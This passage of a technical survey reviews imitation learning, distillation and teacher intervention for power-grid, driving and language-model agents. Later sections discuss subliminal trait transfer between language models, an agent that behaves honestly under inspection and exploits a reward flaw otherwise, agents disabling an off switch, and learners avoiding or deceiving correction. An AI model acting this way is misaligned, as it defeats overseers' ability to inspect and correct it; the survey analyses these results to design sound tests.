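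The network then ran the grid, with varying amounts of help from simulation. In the simplest version, a program simulated each action the network chose and cancelled any that would cause or worsen an overload. In the hybrid agents, a rule-based expert also took over whenever a line was already overloaded.

| Agent | Days completed, no outages | Days completed, random outages | Mean computing time |
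|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy expert | 99.7% | 81.8% | 677 ms |
| N-1 expert | 100.0% | 92.4% | 4,700 ms |
| Network alone | 96.3% | 86.3% | 0.6 ms |
| Network with its action checked | 99.0% | 89.6% | 11 ms |
| Hybrid with greedy expert | 99.9% | 93.8% | 33 ms |
| Hybrid with N-1 expert | 100.0% | 95.2% | 93 ms |

The hybrid with the N-1 expert completed more days with random outages than the expert itself, in about a fiftieth of the computing time. In the hybrids, however, the network acted only when the highest loading was between 0.97 and 1.0, and the expert handled the overloads.

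De Jong and colleagues were surprised that a network trained to copy the expert could help an agent outperform that expert. They suggest that the network's bias against rare actions was useful, because an action that works in many situations may leave the grid more robust than one that suits only a few.

The mixed training data could also explain the result. The network learned from both experts, so it could have made the hybrid that used greedy search more cautious, like the N-1 expert. The N-1 expert also switched to greedy search during random outages, while the hybrids could still use the network. Training a network only on the greedy expert's choices would help separate these explanations.

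### Soft labels

Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, kept the results that a greedy expert normally discards. For each situation, the expert simulated every action a and predicted the highest loading it would leave, ρ̂(a). The score for the action was the spare capacity:

e(a) = 1 − ρ̂(a)

They turned the scores into weights that add up to 1:

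weight of a = exp(e(a) ÷ τ) ÷ sum of exp(e(b) ÷ τ) over all actions b

The temperature τ determines how strongly the weights favour the best action. Hassouna and colleagues set it to 0.01, so an action that leaves the loading 0.01 higher than another gets a little over a third of its weight. Here are the labels for three actions:

| Action (invented figures) | Predicted highest loading | Hard label | Soft label |
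|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.880 | 100% | 52.5% |
| B | 0.881 | 0% | 47.5% |
| C | 0.950 | 0% | 0.05% |

The soft label shows that A and B are nearly interchangeable. Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the label's weights and the network's probabilities. KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and it is zero when they are the same.

Hassouna and colleagues tested the labels on the 118-substation grid with the 2,030 actions from HUGO. They trained an ordinary neural network and a graph neural network, which passes information along the grid's connections so that its representation of a line reflects the equipment around it. The greedy expert scored 37.91.

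| Network | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 37.54 | 40.73 |
| Graph neural network | 38.28 | 43.84 |

With hard labels, both networks scored about the same as the expert, and the graph network was only slightly better than the ordinary one. Soft labels raised the ordinary network's score by 3.19 points and the graph network's by 5.56, so most of the graph network's advantage appeared with soft labels.

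Like the Senior, these agents simulated actions in the order their networks ranked them and took the first that brought the highest loading below 0.9. The expert instead took the action with the lowest loading. The hard-label agents used the same rule as the soft-label agents but did no better than the expert, so this difference does not explain why the soft-label agents did better.

Hassouna and colleagues think that soft labels teach the network which actions work across many situations. De Jong and colleagues explain their hybrids in a similar way, but the hard-label networks did not beat the expert, which suggests that a bias towards common actions is not enough by itself. The two studies used different grids, so the comparison is only suggestive.

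The abstract reports a 17% improvement over the expert. That figure matches the version that scored 44.43, which also checked its top ten actions against further line losses. Without this check, the improvement was about 16%. The two versions differed by 0.59 points, which is small compared with a standard deviation of more than 3 points across the 20 test seeds.

Training on soft labels also compares well with training from reward. After Hassouna and colleagues fixed a fault that had made some switching actions invalid near disconnected lines, the Senior from HUGO scored 39.40. The ordinary network with soft labels scored slightly higher, at 40.73, without any reinforcement learning. The agents had different activation thresholds, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, but it suggests that better labels can provide some of the improvement that the pipeline otherwise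 gets from training the Senior.

The labels have the same short horizon as the greedy expert, so an action that causes trouble an hour later can still get a high weight. Hassouna and colleagues also left out situations where no action could resolve the overload at the next step, so the network had no examples of the worst emergencies. Because the greedy expert controlled the grid during data collection, the labels covered the situations the expert reached rather than those the learner would reach.

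### Samples from a trained teacher

When the expert is a trained network, it assigns a probability to each action. Dmitruka and Freivalds recorded situations with a loading above 0.85, drew three actions from the expert's policy for each one, and trained their decision tree on those actions instead of the probabilities. The same situation could therefore appear with three different labels. They also trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 trees.

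| Agent | Agreement with the teacher's top choice | Three-week episodes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher network | – | 37 of 100 |
| Decision tree | 78.3% | 59 of 100 |
| Random forest | 63.3% | 59 of 100 |

The forest agreed with the teacher less often than the tree did but survived about as long, with 472,804 steps in total against the tree's 472,802. Agreement with the teacher was therefore a poor guide to how well a student would run the grid. One leaf of the tree covered 89.6% of the samples and always gave the same action, so the tree could reach its 78.3% agreement without learning many fine distinctions.

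Dmitruka and Freivalds offer three explanations for why the students did better. One is the randomness in the teacher's choices, which the students did not share. The teacher's final entropy, a measure of randomness, was about 1.40, about as random as choosing evenly among four actions.

This is plausible, but the study has no control in which the teacher always takes its own top choice. If that teacher also completed 59 episodes, removing the randomness would explain the whole gain. If it completed only 37, the students must have gained something else from distillation.

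They also suggest that the students benefited from training only on stressed situations. But the teacher's training had skipped stable periods too, so the difference may have been small. Finally, they suggest that trees make good use of switch positions, which are discrete. The two students relied mainly on switch positions, while the teacher relied on line loading. No experiment varied either factor separately, and the forest doesn't help decide between the three explanations because they all apply to both the forest and the tree.

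The tree completed more episodes, but it was not always safe. In one completed episode, it briefly loaded a line to more than 20% over its limit. Grid2Op allows short overloads, but an operator might not. Rules based on switch positions could also fail when the same positions occur with different power flows. The test used only the 14-substation grid and no opponent, so it gives little indication of how a small tree would perform on a grid with tens of thousands of actions.

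### An expert that sees more than the learner

More data can't help a learner copy an expert's decision that depends on information the learner can't see. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2021) calls the resulting difference between the expert's policy and the learner's the imitation gap.

Suppose a student must choose one of four doors. The first has a code lock, and opening it earns a reward of 1. The other three are unlocked. One hides a reward of 2 and the other two hide a penalty of 2, and their positions change at random each time. An expert that knows where the reward is always opens the right door. The student doesn't know this and sees the expert open each of the three unlocked doors equally often, so it learns to pick one of them at random. Its average reward is (2 − 2 − 2) ÷ 3, or about −0.67. Without the expert's knowledge,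 the student's best policy is to learn the code and collect 1 each time, but the expert never demonstrates this.

Weihs and colleagues prove that the same averaging happens in general. When several situations look the same to the learner, the best imitation gives each action the average probability that the expert gives it across those situations. DAgger does not solve the problem, because the expert still bases its labels on information the learner lacks.

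Their remedy, which they call adaptive insubordination, lets the student ignore the teacher where imitation cannot work. They add an auxiliary policy that sees only what the student sees and learns purely by imitation. If it can reproduce the teacher's choice, the student probably can too. The student's training loss combines imitation and reward:

loss = w × imitation loss + (1 − w) × reinforcement-learning loss

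w = exp(−α × d)

d is the KL divergence between the teacher's policy and the auxiliary one, and α sets how quickly the weight w falls as they diverge. When the auxiliary policy matches the teacher's, d is 0 and w is 1, so the student only imitates. In the room with four doors, the teacher always picks the same door, while the auxiliary policy chooses evenly among three, so d is the natural logarithm of 3. If α were 4, w would be 1/81 and the student would learn almost entirely from reward.

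In the door experiment, methods that only imitated, including DAgger, scored −0.59. Reinforcement learning alone scored 0, the score for an agent that never finds the code. Adaptive insubordination scored 1, the best possible result without the hidden information.

The advantage was less consistent on harder tasks. After full training on navigating to a given point in a simulated home, adaptive insubordination succeeded 88.2% of the time, against 76.7% for imitation and 79.0% for reinforcement learning. When the task was to find a type of object, reinforcement learning alone succeeded slightly more often, at 31.6% against 29.9% for adaptive insubordination.

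Weihs and colleagues also varied how far the teacher and student could see in a grid of squares. Students learned better policies from teachers whose view was closer to their own, so a more knowledgeable expert can be a worse teacher. The forecasts in de Jong and colleagues' study may create a similar gap between what the expert and the learner can see on the power grid. Adding the forecasts to the learner's input would reduce this gap, and an agent that simulates its actions at run time already gets some of the same information.

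### Scoring the learner's own steps

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's main idea to language models: the learner acts, and the teacher assesses the situations the learner reaches. Instead of naming a single correct action, the teacher gives a probability for each token, the word or part of a word that a language model produces at each step. Zhao and Yu (2026), in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, describe the usual training target for language-model agents. It is the average, over histories that the student produced, of

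KL(student's probabilities ‖ teacher's probabilities)

In practice, training estimates this from the token the student chose. If the student gave that token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gave it 0.1, training makes the student less likely to produce it again. The student gets feedback on every token, but not on whether it completed the task.

When such a student fails, compounding error is a plausible cause, because its mistakes may have led to situations that the teacher can't handle either. Zhao and Yu tested this with a teacher of 9 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and a student of 4 billion. They found the points where the untrained student disagreed most with the teacher, then had the teacher continue from each point eight times. The tasks were text versions of household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld).

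| Environment | Student's success from these points | Teacher's success from these points |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 39.9% | 44.2% |
| WebShop | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| ScienceWorld | 18.6% | 27.5% |

Zhao and Yu conclude that the teacher could still finish from these points, so compounding error is not the full explanation. But the teacher's advantage was modest and most of its attempts failed in every environment, so many of these situations were hard for both models.

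Zhao and Yu's explanation is that the teacher scores each token without seeing how the episode ends. Another search or look around the room seems reasonable at any one step, but the agent has limited turns, and too many such delays use them up. They showed the teacher one of its own successful continuations and had it score the student's text again. In ALFWorld, the teacher's probabilities for the student's hedging words fell by 8.2%, compared with 3.5% for the rest of the student's reasoning.

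They used this effect to correct the teacher before training the student. For each selected point, they kept the shortest continuation that either agreed with other attempts or was accepted by a language model acting as judge. The teacher then scored the student's text with access to that continuation, and a copy of the teacher learned to give the same scores without it. The student trained on the copy's scores.

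| Environment | Success with original teacher's scores | Success with corrected scores | Out of turns, original | Out of turns, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 65.8% | 81.9% | 34.3% | 19.5% |
| WebShop | 34.6% | 55.9% | 55.9% | 27.5% |
| ScienceWorld | 34.6% | 47.8% | 31.9% | 17.1% |

The improvement is large, and the method beat three competing methods in all twelve combinations of model and task. It is less certain that the gap between acting and scoring was the main fault. The original teacher ran out of turns in 39.8% of its own ALFWorld episodes, so the student may have learned to finish slowly by copying it. Choosing the shortest successful continuation also corrects that habit.

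A control experiment partly supports this reading. When Zhao and Yu trained the teacher only to reproduce the selected continuations, without corrected scores, its student reached 76.8% in ALFWorld, 46.7% in WebShop and 41.0% in ScienceWorld. These results account for roughly half to two thirds of the full improvement, and the corrected scores added the rest.

The correction took 19,200 extra episodes for each combination, and it needs an environment that a program can reset to an earlier state, which is possible in a grid simulator but not on a real grid. The soft labels for grid control have a weakness similar to that of the original teacher's scores, because they rate an action only by the next step. Simulating further ahead before assigning the weights might help in the same way.

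### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A learner can also pick up things that nobody meant to teach it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a language model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Filtering out references to the trait did not prevent this.

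The effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model, or the same starting weights. The Junior could not acquire a trait from the Tutor this way, because the Tutor is a search program with no weights. The condition does hold when a model teaches a copy of itself, as the 4-billion-parameter model did in one of Zhao and Yu's experiments. In such cases, inspecting the training examples for unwanted content may not be enough, and the designer also needs to test the student's behaviour outside its training task.

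## Training with a senior policy that can intervene

Besides supplying examples or scores, a senior policy can replace the junior's action during training before it takes effect. This prevents some accidents. It also changes the junior's experience, because the next situation then follows from the senior policy's action. In plain DAgger, by contrast, the expert mostly labels situations after the junior has encountered them.

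A gate decides whose action the system carries out:

executed action = the junior's proposal if g = 0, or the senior policy's action if g = 1

The arrangements below differ mainly in how they set g. In all of them, the senior policy or a rule acting on its behalf makes the decision.

### Sharing control by weight

The gate can also take values between 0 and 1. *Towards Physically Safe Reinforcement Learning under Supervision* (2019) describes a robot that follows a weighted average of a supervisor and a learned policy. The supervisor has most of the weight at first, and the weight shifts to the learner as training goes on.

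Each shift in the weights changes what the learner must do. Suppose the supervisor's motor command is 2, the learner's is 6, and the supervisor has 75% of the weight. The robot receives 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3. If the weights then become equal, the same two commands produce 4, and the learner must lower its command from 6 to 4 to bring the result back to 3. The method therefore trains a second network, the "pioneer", so that the robot receives the same command under the next weights as it does with the present network under the current ones. The pioneer takes over for the next set of trials.

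Averaging the senior's and junior's actions works only when the result is also a sensible action. A grid operator can't carry out half of one substation split and half of another, and if one policy swerves left around an obstacle while the other swerves right, the average is to drive straight into it. Choosing one of the two policies at random avoids this problem because the system always carries out an action that one of them chose. But if the weight or probability is fixed, the junior has as much control in dangerous moments as in easy ones.

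### Advice under a fixed budget

In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) studied a senior policy that can advise the junior only a limited number of times. They had in mind human learners, whose patience is limited, and they also warned that too much advice could hold back a junior that differs greatly from its teacher. The two agents need to share only a set of actions, so they can observe the world differently and use different learning algorithms.

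The simplest plan is to spend the whole budget at the start, when the junior knows least. Torrey and Taylor expected advice to be worth more in situations where the choice of action matters, so they defined the importance of a situation s as

I(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the senior policy's estimate of the total reward that follows action a in situation s. If all actions lead to similar rewards, the importance is low and the senior policy saves its advice. In the arcade game Pac-Man, for example, some moves can lose the game, but many hardly matter.

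Advice is still wasted if the junior was about to do the right thing anyway. In one version, the junior announces its action first and the senior policy corrects only mistakes. In another, the senior policy predicts the junior's action from its past behaviour. In Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the predictions were right about half the time at best, compared with a third for random guessing. Across both tasks, Torrey and Taylor found that the effect of the same amount of advice could depend on when the junior received it.

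The junior's starting estimates of each action's value also mattered. If these are optimistic, the junior keeps trying actions it hasn't explored and is slow to repeat the advised ones, so Torrey and Taylor used pessimistic estimates.

A weakness of the importance measure is that it depends on the worst available action, even if the junior would never choose it. On a stressed power grid, at least one available action is nearly always disastrous, so almost every situation could count as important. A junior that started as a copy of a competent expert would rarely need a warning about disastrous actions.

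### Intervening on value

The gate in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) measures how much the junior's own proposal would lose. The senior policy intervenes if

V(s) − Q(s, junior's action) > ε

V(s) is the expected return, or total discounted reward, if the senior policy acts itself. Q is the expected return if the junior's action goes ahead once and the senior policy controls every step afterwards. The tolerance ε sets how far Q can fall below V(s) before the senior policy intervenes. If the junior chooses partly at random, the gate uses the average Q over the junior's possible actions.

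This gate and the importance gate can give different results in the same situation. For example, when a line is overloaded, the senior policy might favor splitting substation A while the junior proposes splitting substation B.

| Action (invented figures) | Senior policy's estimate of the return |
|---|---|
| Split substation A | 90 |
| Split substation B | 88 |
| Disconnect another loaded line | 10 |

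With an importance threshold of 50, the importance gate intervenes, because 90 − 10 = 80 is above the threshold. With an ε of 5, the value gate lets the junior continue, because its proposal loses only 90 − 88 = 2. A bad action would lose a lot here, but the junior's proposal already avoids that loss.

The two gates can also disagree the other way round. If the three estimates were 90, 80 and 78, the importance would be only 12, so the importance gate would not trigger. The value gate would, because the junior's proposal would be 10 below the highest estimate.

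### When the senior policy is imperfect

Many earlier methods intervene when the junior's choice differs from the senior policy's. This works well if the senior policy is nearly always right. Xue and colleagues give the example of a car stuck behind a slow vehicle, where the junior tries to overtake but the cautious senior policy would keep following. If every disagreement triggers an intervention, the car never overtakes and the junior never learns whether overtaking was a good idea.

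They prove that a gate of this kind ties the return of the pair to that of the senior policy from both sides, so the pair can neither fall far below it nor rise far above it. The value gate has only a lower bound:

return of the pair ≥ return of the senior policy − (1 − β) × ε ÷ (1 − γ)

γ is the discount factor, and β is the rate of intervention, weighted towards situations where the two policies differ most. Each action that passes the gate loses at most ε by the senior policy's estimate, and discounted losses of ε at every step add up to ε ÷ (1 − γ). With an ε of 0.1, a γ of 0.99 and a β of 0.2, the pair's return can be at most 8 below the senior policy's.

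There is no matching upper bound because the gate lets through any action that the senior policy rates above its own. If its estimates are right, taking such an action once and then following the senior policy again beats following it throughout. A junior that finds such actions in many situations can surpass the senior policy by a wide margin.

In practice, an imperfect senior policy can still hold the junior back. Q estimates how good an action is if the senior policy takes over again at the next step, but overtaking needs many steps. A cautious senior driver who took the wheel halfway through might pull back in, so Q could be low for pulling out even if the junior would have completed the manoeuvre safely. The tolerance allows actions that look slightly worse but blocks a plan whose first step looks much worse.

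The gate also depends on accurate estimates. Before training the junior, Xue and colleagues ran the senior policy with random noise and used the results to train several networks that each estimate Q. The senior policy intervenes if the average estimate shows a large loss or if the networks disagree strongly, which suggests an unfamiliar situation. In simulated control tasks, the juniors earned more reward than their imperfect senior policies in environments kept back for testing.

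On a power grid, a rule-based expert could use a simpler version of this gate by simulating both actions and comparing their highest line loadings. This version would have the same short horizon as the Tutor.

### Intervening on uncertainty

Disagreement among several estimates of an action's value shows that the senior policy's estimate of that value is uncertain. For language-model agents, *UOPD* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how confident the teacher is in the action the student proposes. If that confidence is low, the teacher's action replaces the student's.

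The teacher intervenes when the uncertainty score of the student's proposed action exceeds a threshold, which adapts to recent scores. If the target intervention rate is 30%, the teacher replaces proposals that are more uncertain than 70% of those in recent episodes. The target falls to 5% during training. The student learns from its own actions by on-policy distillation and imitates the teacher's replacements directly.

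Zhang and colleagues first tested the timing of interventions without training either model. The student alone completed about 14% of the household tasks in ALFWorld. Replacing one action at a random step raised this to 16%, and replacing one at a low-confidence step raised it to 26%. Because neither model had learned anything, the gain came entirely from the student resuming in a better situation.

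In full training, the method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter student's success in the shopping tasks of WebShop from 52.3% to 58.6%, compared with ordinary on-policy distillation. Further tests with a 3-billion-parameter student separated the parts of the method:

| Version | Success on unseen ALFWorld tasks |
|---|---|
| Full method | 88.8% |
| Teacher's corrections used for training but not carried out | 84.3% |
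| Interventions at random steps | 83.8% |
| Corrections carried out but not imitated | 80.8% |

The student therefore seems to benefit both from reaching better situations and from copying the actions that led there. The averages cover three evaluation seeds, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. More intervention was not always better, as a schedule that started at 50% and ended at 30% reduced WebShop success from 69.3% to 59.4%.

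This gate may limit the student in the same way as a gate that intervenes on every disagreement, because low confidence in an action is close to disagreement with it. For example, a cautious teacher would rarely pull out to overtake, so it would have little confidence in a student that did. The students in the main comparison did have lower success rates than their teacher in every test, but they were also much smaller models.

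Zhang and colleagues also prove that the gain from these interventions equals the expected sum, over all replaced actions, of

Q(teacher's action) − Q(student's action)

where Q now assumes that the student continues afterwards. A correction that only an expert could follow up may be worth little to a weak student, even if the teacher rates it highly.

### Adaptive takeover in a driving simulator

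Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, trained a student to change lanes on a simulated highway. Their gate responds to a safety cost:

cost = max(0, 1 − gap ÷ (1.2 seconds × speed))

At 20 metres per second, the car needs a gap of 24 metres to avoid any cost, and a gap of 18 metres gives a cost of 0.25. If the cost at the previous step was above a threshold, the teacher drives until the end of the episode. The teacher had learned in a simpler environment, where it earned a reward just for moving.

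Two other mechanisms affect how the student learns. Actions that the teacher considers unlikely incur a penalty, which grows when the student breaks its safety limit. The student also learns less from a teacher action that it would be very unlikely to take itself.

The results in medium traffic were as follows:

| Policy | Reward | Safety cost | Share of episodes with a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 30.37 | 0.25 | 1% |
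| Untrained student | 16.29 | 1.96 | 75% |
| PPO with a safety limit, no teacher | 42.54 | 0.68 | 5% |
| Earlier method with teacher takeovers | 44.55 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Final student | 47.34 | 0.11 | 1% |

The final student earned much more reward than its teacher, but the teacher had not trained on that reward. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether a student could surpass a teacher that had trained on the same task. The differences in crashes between the better methods are also small in absolute terms, at one or two per hundred episodes.

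Huang and colleagues also tested the policies among cars replayed from recordings of a Californian highway. The student crashed in 9% of those episodes, compared with 11% for the earlier takeover method and 15% for PPO with a safety limit. The student was far less safe here than in the original simulator. The replayed cars followed their recorded paths, so they could not brake or make room for the student as real drivers might.

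Removing parts of the method shows that takeover alone teaches the student little. A student trained with a fixed takeover rule and none of the other mechanisms crashed in 39% of medium-traffic episodes. Reducing the weight of unsuitable teacher actions lowered the crash rate to 21%, then adding the penalty lowered it to 6%, and adapting the threshold lowered it to 1%. Each mechanism's share of the improvement might differ if they were added in another order.

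The teacher intervened less and less during training, and less often than in the earlier method. After each round, the threshold changes according to

new threshold = old threshold + 0.5 × (reference rate − recent intervention rate)

within fixed limits. A reference rate of 5% gave the highest reward of the four that Huang and colleagues tried. When interventions fall below 5%, the threshold rises, which makes further interventions less likely. The falling rate therefore reflects a more permissive gate as well as a safer student, and the curve alone can't show how much each contributed.

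### Handing over control completely

Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2026), in *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique*, start from the opposite default. Their senior policy, an existing controller that works but could be better, acts unless the junior's proposal passes one of two tests:

- The junior's critic, a network that estimates future reward, rates the proposal above the best value so far in the episode by at least a margin ν.
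- A random number between 0 and 1 is no higher than p × λᵏ, where k is the number of steps since the episode began.

The first test favours actions that seem to make progress. The second lets the junior take some risks, mostly early in the episode. At the first step there is no best value yet, so the junior always chooses the action.

Bolychev and colleagues suggest a starting p between 0.8 and 1, with λ chosen so that the random test gives the junior about 20% of the steps. In an episode of 1,000 steps that starts with p at 0.9, a λ of about 0.9955 would do this. The junior's chance of acting through the random test would fall from 90% at the first step to 57% after 100 steps and 9% after 500. Between episodes, p and λ rise towards 1. When both reach 1, the junior controls every step and the designer can remove the old controller.

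This is an advantage over residual reinforcement learning, a common alternative in which the junior learns a correction to add to the old controller's action. A system trained that way can't run without the old controller.

The mathematical argument for the method concerns tasks in which the agent must reach a goal and stay there. Suppose the old controller does so with probability at least 1 − ε from any starting point. While λ is below 1, the junior can take control only a limited number of times in an episode:

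1. Each time a proposal passes the first test, the best value rises by at least ν. The critic's estimates have a maximum, so this can happen only finitely often.
2. The random test becomes ever less likely to succeed. Over an unlimited episode, it succeeds p ÷ (1 − λ) times on average, or 200 times with the figures above.
3. After the junior's last turn, the old controller acts alone and reaches the goal with its usual probability.

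Bolychev and colleagues offer this as an interpretation of their results, not a guarantee, because real episodes end. The argument would also hold for a junior that learned nothing, since the old controller always completes the task. A high success rate early in training is therefore not evidence that the junior is competent.

The results after the handover are more informative. Bolychev and colleagues derive a separate lower bound for the junior acting alone, which allows for some loss once the old controller is removed. On simulated control tasks, their method matched or exceeded the returns of competing methods. It also reached the goal most often, both during training and after the handover. The method does not enforce safety limits at any stage.

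### When to withdraw the senior policy

The handover above follows a schedule, but the best time to hand over may depend on how quickly the junior learns. *RetireOPD* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) withdraws the teacher according to the student's progress. The teacher scores the student's words during training but never replaces the student's actions, so the study provides evidence about withdrawing guidance but not about withdrawing intervention.

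The teacher and student are language models of the same size. The teacher also receives written tips about the task, and it first learns by reinforcement learning to make use of them. The student then learns without the tips, partly from the teacher's scores and partly from reward. The method withdraws the teacher at the first check where both of these conditions hold:

- The gap between the teacher's and the student's probabilities has stopped shrinking.
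- The student's recent success rate is at least 90% of the teacher's.

If imitation stops narrowing the gap between student and teacher, either the student has little left to learn from the teacher or the reward is training it to take different actions. The second condition prevents a temporary stall from removing the teacher too soon. With 3-billion-parameter models, the teacher completed 79.7% of ALFWorld tasks, so the student had to complete about 72%.

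| Training of the 3-billion-parameter student | Step at which the teacher left | Success in ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions | 60 | 93.8% |
| Success condition only | 50 | 89.0% |
| Gap condition only | 100 | 89.0% |
| Teacher never leaves | – | 82.8% |
| No teacher, reward only | 0 | 75.0% |

The student surpassed its teacher in all six combinations of model size and task. Withdrawing the teacher clearly helped here, but the exact timing may matter less than the table suggests. With slightly different settings, the teacher was withdrawn at step 55 or step 65, and the student's success rate was 90.6% or 89.1%. Withdrawal at step 95 gave 91.4%. The success rate did not rise or fall steadily with later withdrawal, which suggests that chance accounts for several percentage points.

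The version with only the gap condition kept its teacher until step 100, later than the version that required both conditions. Dropping a condition can't delay the teacher's withdrawal within the same run, so the two runs must have developed differently, which makes the comparison between the conditions weak. Every version that withdrew the teacher still beat the one that kept it by at least six points.

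A senior policy that overrides actions would make the second condition harder to check. The student in Yu and colleagues' study always carried out its own actions, so its success rate measured its own performance. When a senior policy intervenes, the success rate during training reflects the actions of both policies, so the designer has to test the junior alone before deciding that it no longer needs help.

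### What the junior learns from being overridden

An override affects learning as well as the action of the moment. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, start with the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next situation depends only on the present one and the executed action. They add a function

P(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that the system executes action a in situation s when the junior's policy is π. Without overrides, this is simply the probability that the junior chooses a. If a senior policy always brakes at the edge of a cliff, the probability of braking there is 1 whatever the junior proposes. The function can also depend on the whole policy, for instance when a supervisor inspects the junior before letting it act. In a later version of the model, *Discovering Agents* (2022) makes explicit that the junior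 sees the situation but not the override when it chooses.

Whether the junior adapts to overrides depends on how its learning rule values the next situation:

| Learning rule | Value of the next situation | Response to overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Value of the best action there | Ignores them |
| Virtual Sarsa | Value of the action the junior's own policy would choose | Ignores them |
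| Empirical Sarsa | Value of the action the system really executes | Takes account of future overrides, but not of one at the present step |
| Evolution strategies | None; it compares whole policies by their total reward | Takes account of all overrides |

Suppose a road leads to a junction where the junior would take a shortcut worth 10, but the senior policy always makes it take a detour worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no other rewards, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa give the road a value of 9, while Empirical Sarsa gives it 3.6. If another road is worth 5, the junior learns to avoid the junction under Empirical Sarsa but not under the other two rules.

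Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning ignores overrides if it repeatedly tries every action in every situation. A senior policy that always blocks the shortcut prevents the junior from trying it, so the junior may never learn what the shortcut is worth.

The junior must also record the action that the system executed. If it records its own proposal instead, it treats the override as part of the environment, and even Q-learning adapts to it. At the edge of the cliff, the junior would propose accelerating, the senior policy would brake, and the junior would learn that accelerating there is safe.

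Langlois and Everitt compared the rules in a small test of oversight. The agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and a random slip reverses the choice 10% of the time. In either task, it can do the work honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. Before a real task, a supervisor simulates the agent's policy. If the agent exploits the flaw in that simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3.

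Every one of 100 training runs gave the same behaviour for each rule. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the test.

| Learning rule | Task chosen | Behaviour in simulation | Attempted behaviour in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Honest | Exploits | 2.7 |

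Doing both tasks honestly would have earned a reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies earned more by producing an agent that behaved well under inspection and exploited the flaw afterwards. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable despite their poor rewards, because the supervisor catches the agent and can see that the reward is faulty.

Two other tests show a drawback of ignoring overrides. In one, a supervisor can stop the agent unless the agent first disables an off switch. Agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while those trained with Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions become random. The agents that had left the switch alone drank the whisky, and the others avoided it. A learning rule that is unaffected by a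 supervisor's corrections is also unaffected by damage to the agent, unless the designer records the two kinds of change differently.

These results suggest that intervention can go wrong in two ways. If rescue means that the junior loses little reward by taking a risk, a junior that takes account of overrides has little reason to avoid the risk, and it may fail once the senior policy is gone. If an override lowers the reward, the same junior has a reason to escape correction, whether by performing better, staying away from places where the senior policy intervenes, or deceiving the senior policy. Langlois and Everitt cite a study by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a filter on its actions.

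When Xue and colleagues' junior values the next situation, it assumes that the senior policy may still step in, as Empirical Sarsa does. They also subtract a penalty from the reward just before each intervention. This discourages the junior from relying on rescue but gives it another reason to avoid correction. Huang and colleagues' student instead assumes that it will choose the next action itself, as Virtual Sarsa does. The comparisons to Empirical and Virtual Sarsa are approximate because Langlois and Everitt's proofs cover learners that store a separate value for every situation and action, while these methods use neural networks.

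### Measuring reliance and avoidance

The most direct test of what the junior has learned is to switch the senior policy off and run the junior on the same scenarios. Comparing the scores of the junior alone, the senior policy alone and the pair shows how much each policy contributes. Suppose the pair completes 95 of 100 scenarios, the senior policy alone completes 94 and the junior alone completes 60. The junior then adds little to the pair's score. If the junior alone completed 93, it would be close to ready to run without the senior policy.

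The number of interventions is a useful measure of the junior's progress only if the gate stays the same. Huang and colleagues' gate became more permissive during training, and Zhang and colleagues set their intervention rate by a schedule, so the rate in either system could fall without the junior improving. A designer can instead switch off the senior policy, keep a fixed gate running, and count how often the gate would have triggered an intervention. If the gate would fire less often in these runs than in runs with the senior policy on, the junior may be taking more risks when the senior policy can intervene.

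A junior can have a good average score even if it copes badly once something goes wrong. In the driving study, the teacher kept control until the end of the episode, so the student never practised recovering from the situations that triggered a takeover. Starting test runs from those situations would show whether the student can recover.

Avoidance of correction needs a separate test, because a junior that has learned it may still do well with the senior policy switched off. The off-switch task is a useful template because it gives the agent a way to prevent interventions that has no other benefit. If agents trained with overrides use this option more often than agents trained without them, they have learned to avoid correction. The junior must not be able to tell the test from real operation. In Langlois and Everitt's test of oversight, the agent trained by evolution strategies exploited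 the flaw only in the real task, so it would have passed any check confined to the simulated one.

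## Arranging several agents in a running system

A junior agent that does well alone in tests rarely gets sole control of a running system. Fixed rules or other agents usually decide when it may act and whether its choice takes effect. These arrangements can affect the result as much as its training.

### Fixed rules around one learned agent

The simplest hierarchy puts fixed rules around one learned agent, as with the capitalised Senior. The activation threshold determines whether the system consults the Senior, and a simulator check can reject any action it ranks, so it has less authority than its name suggests.

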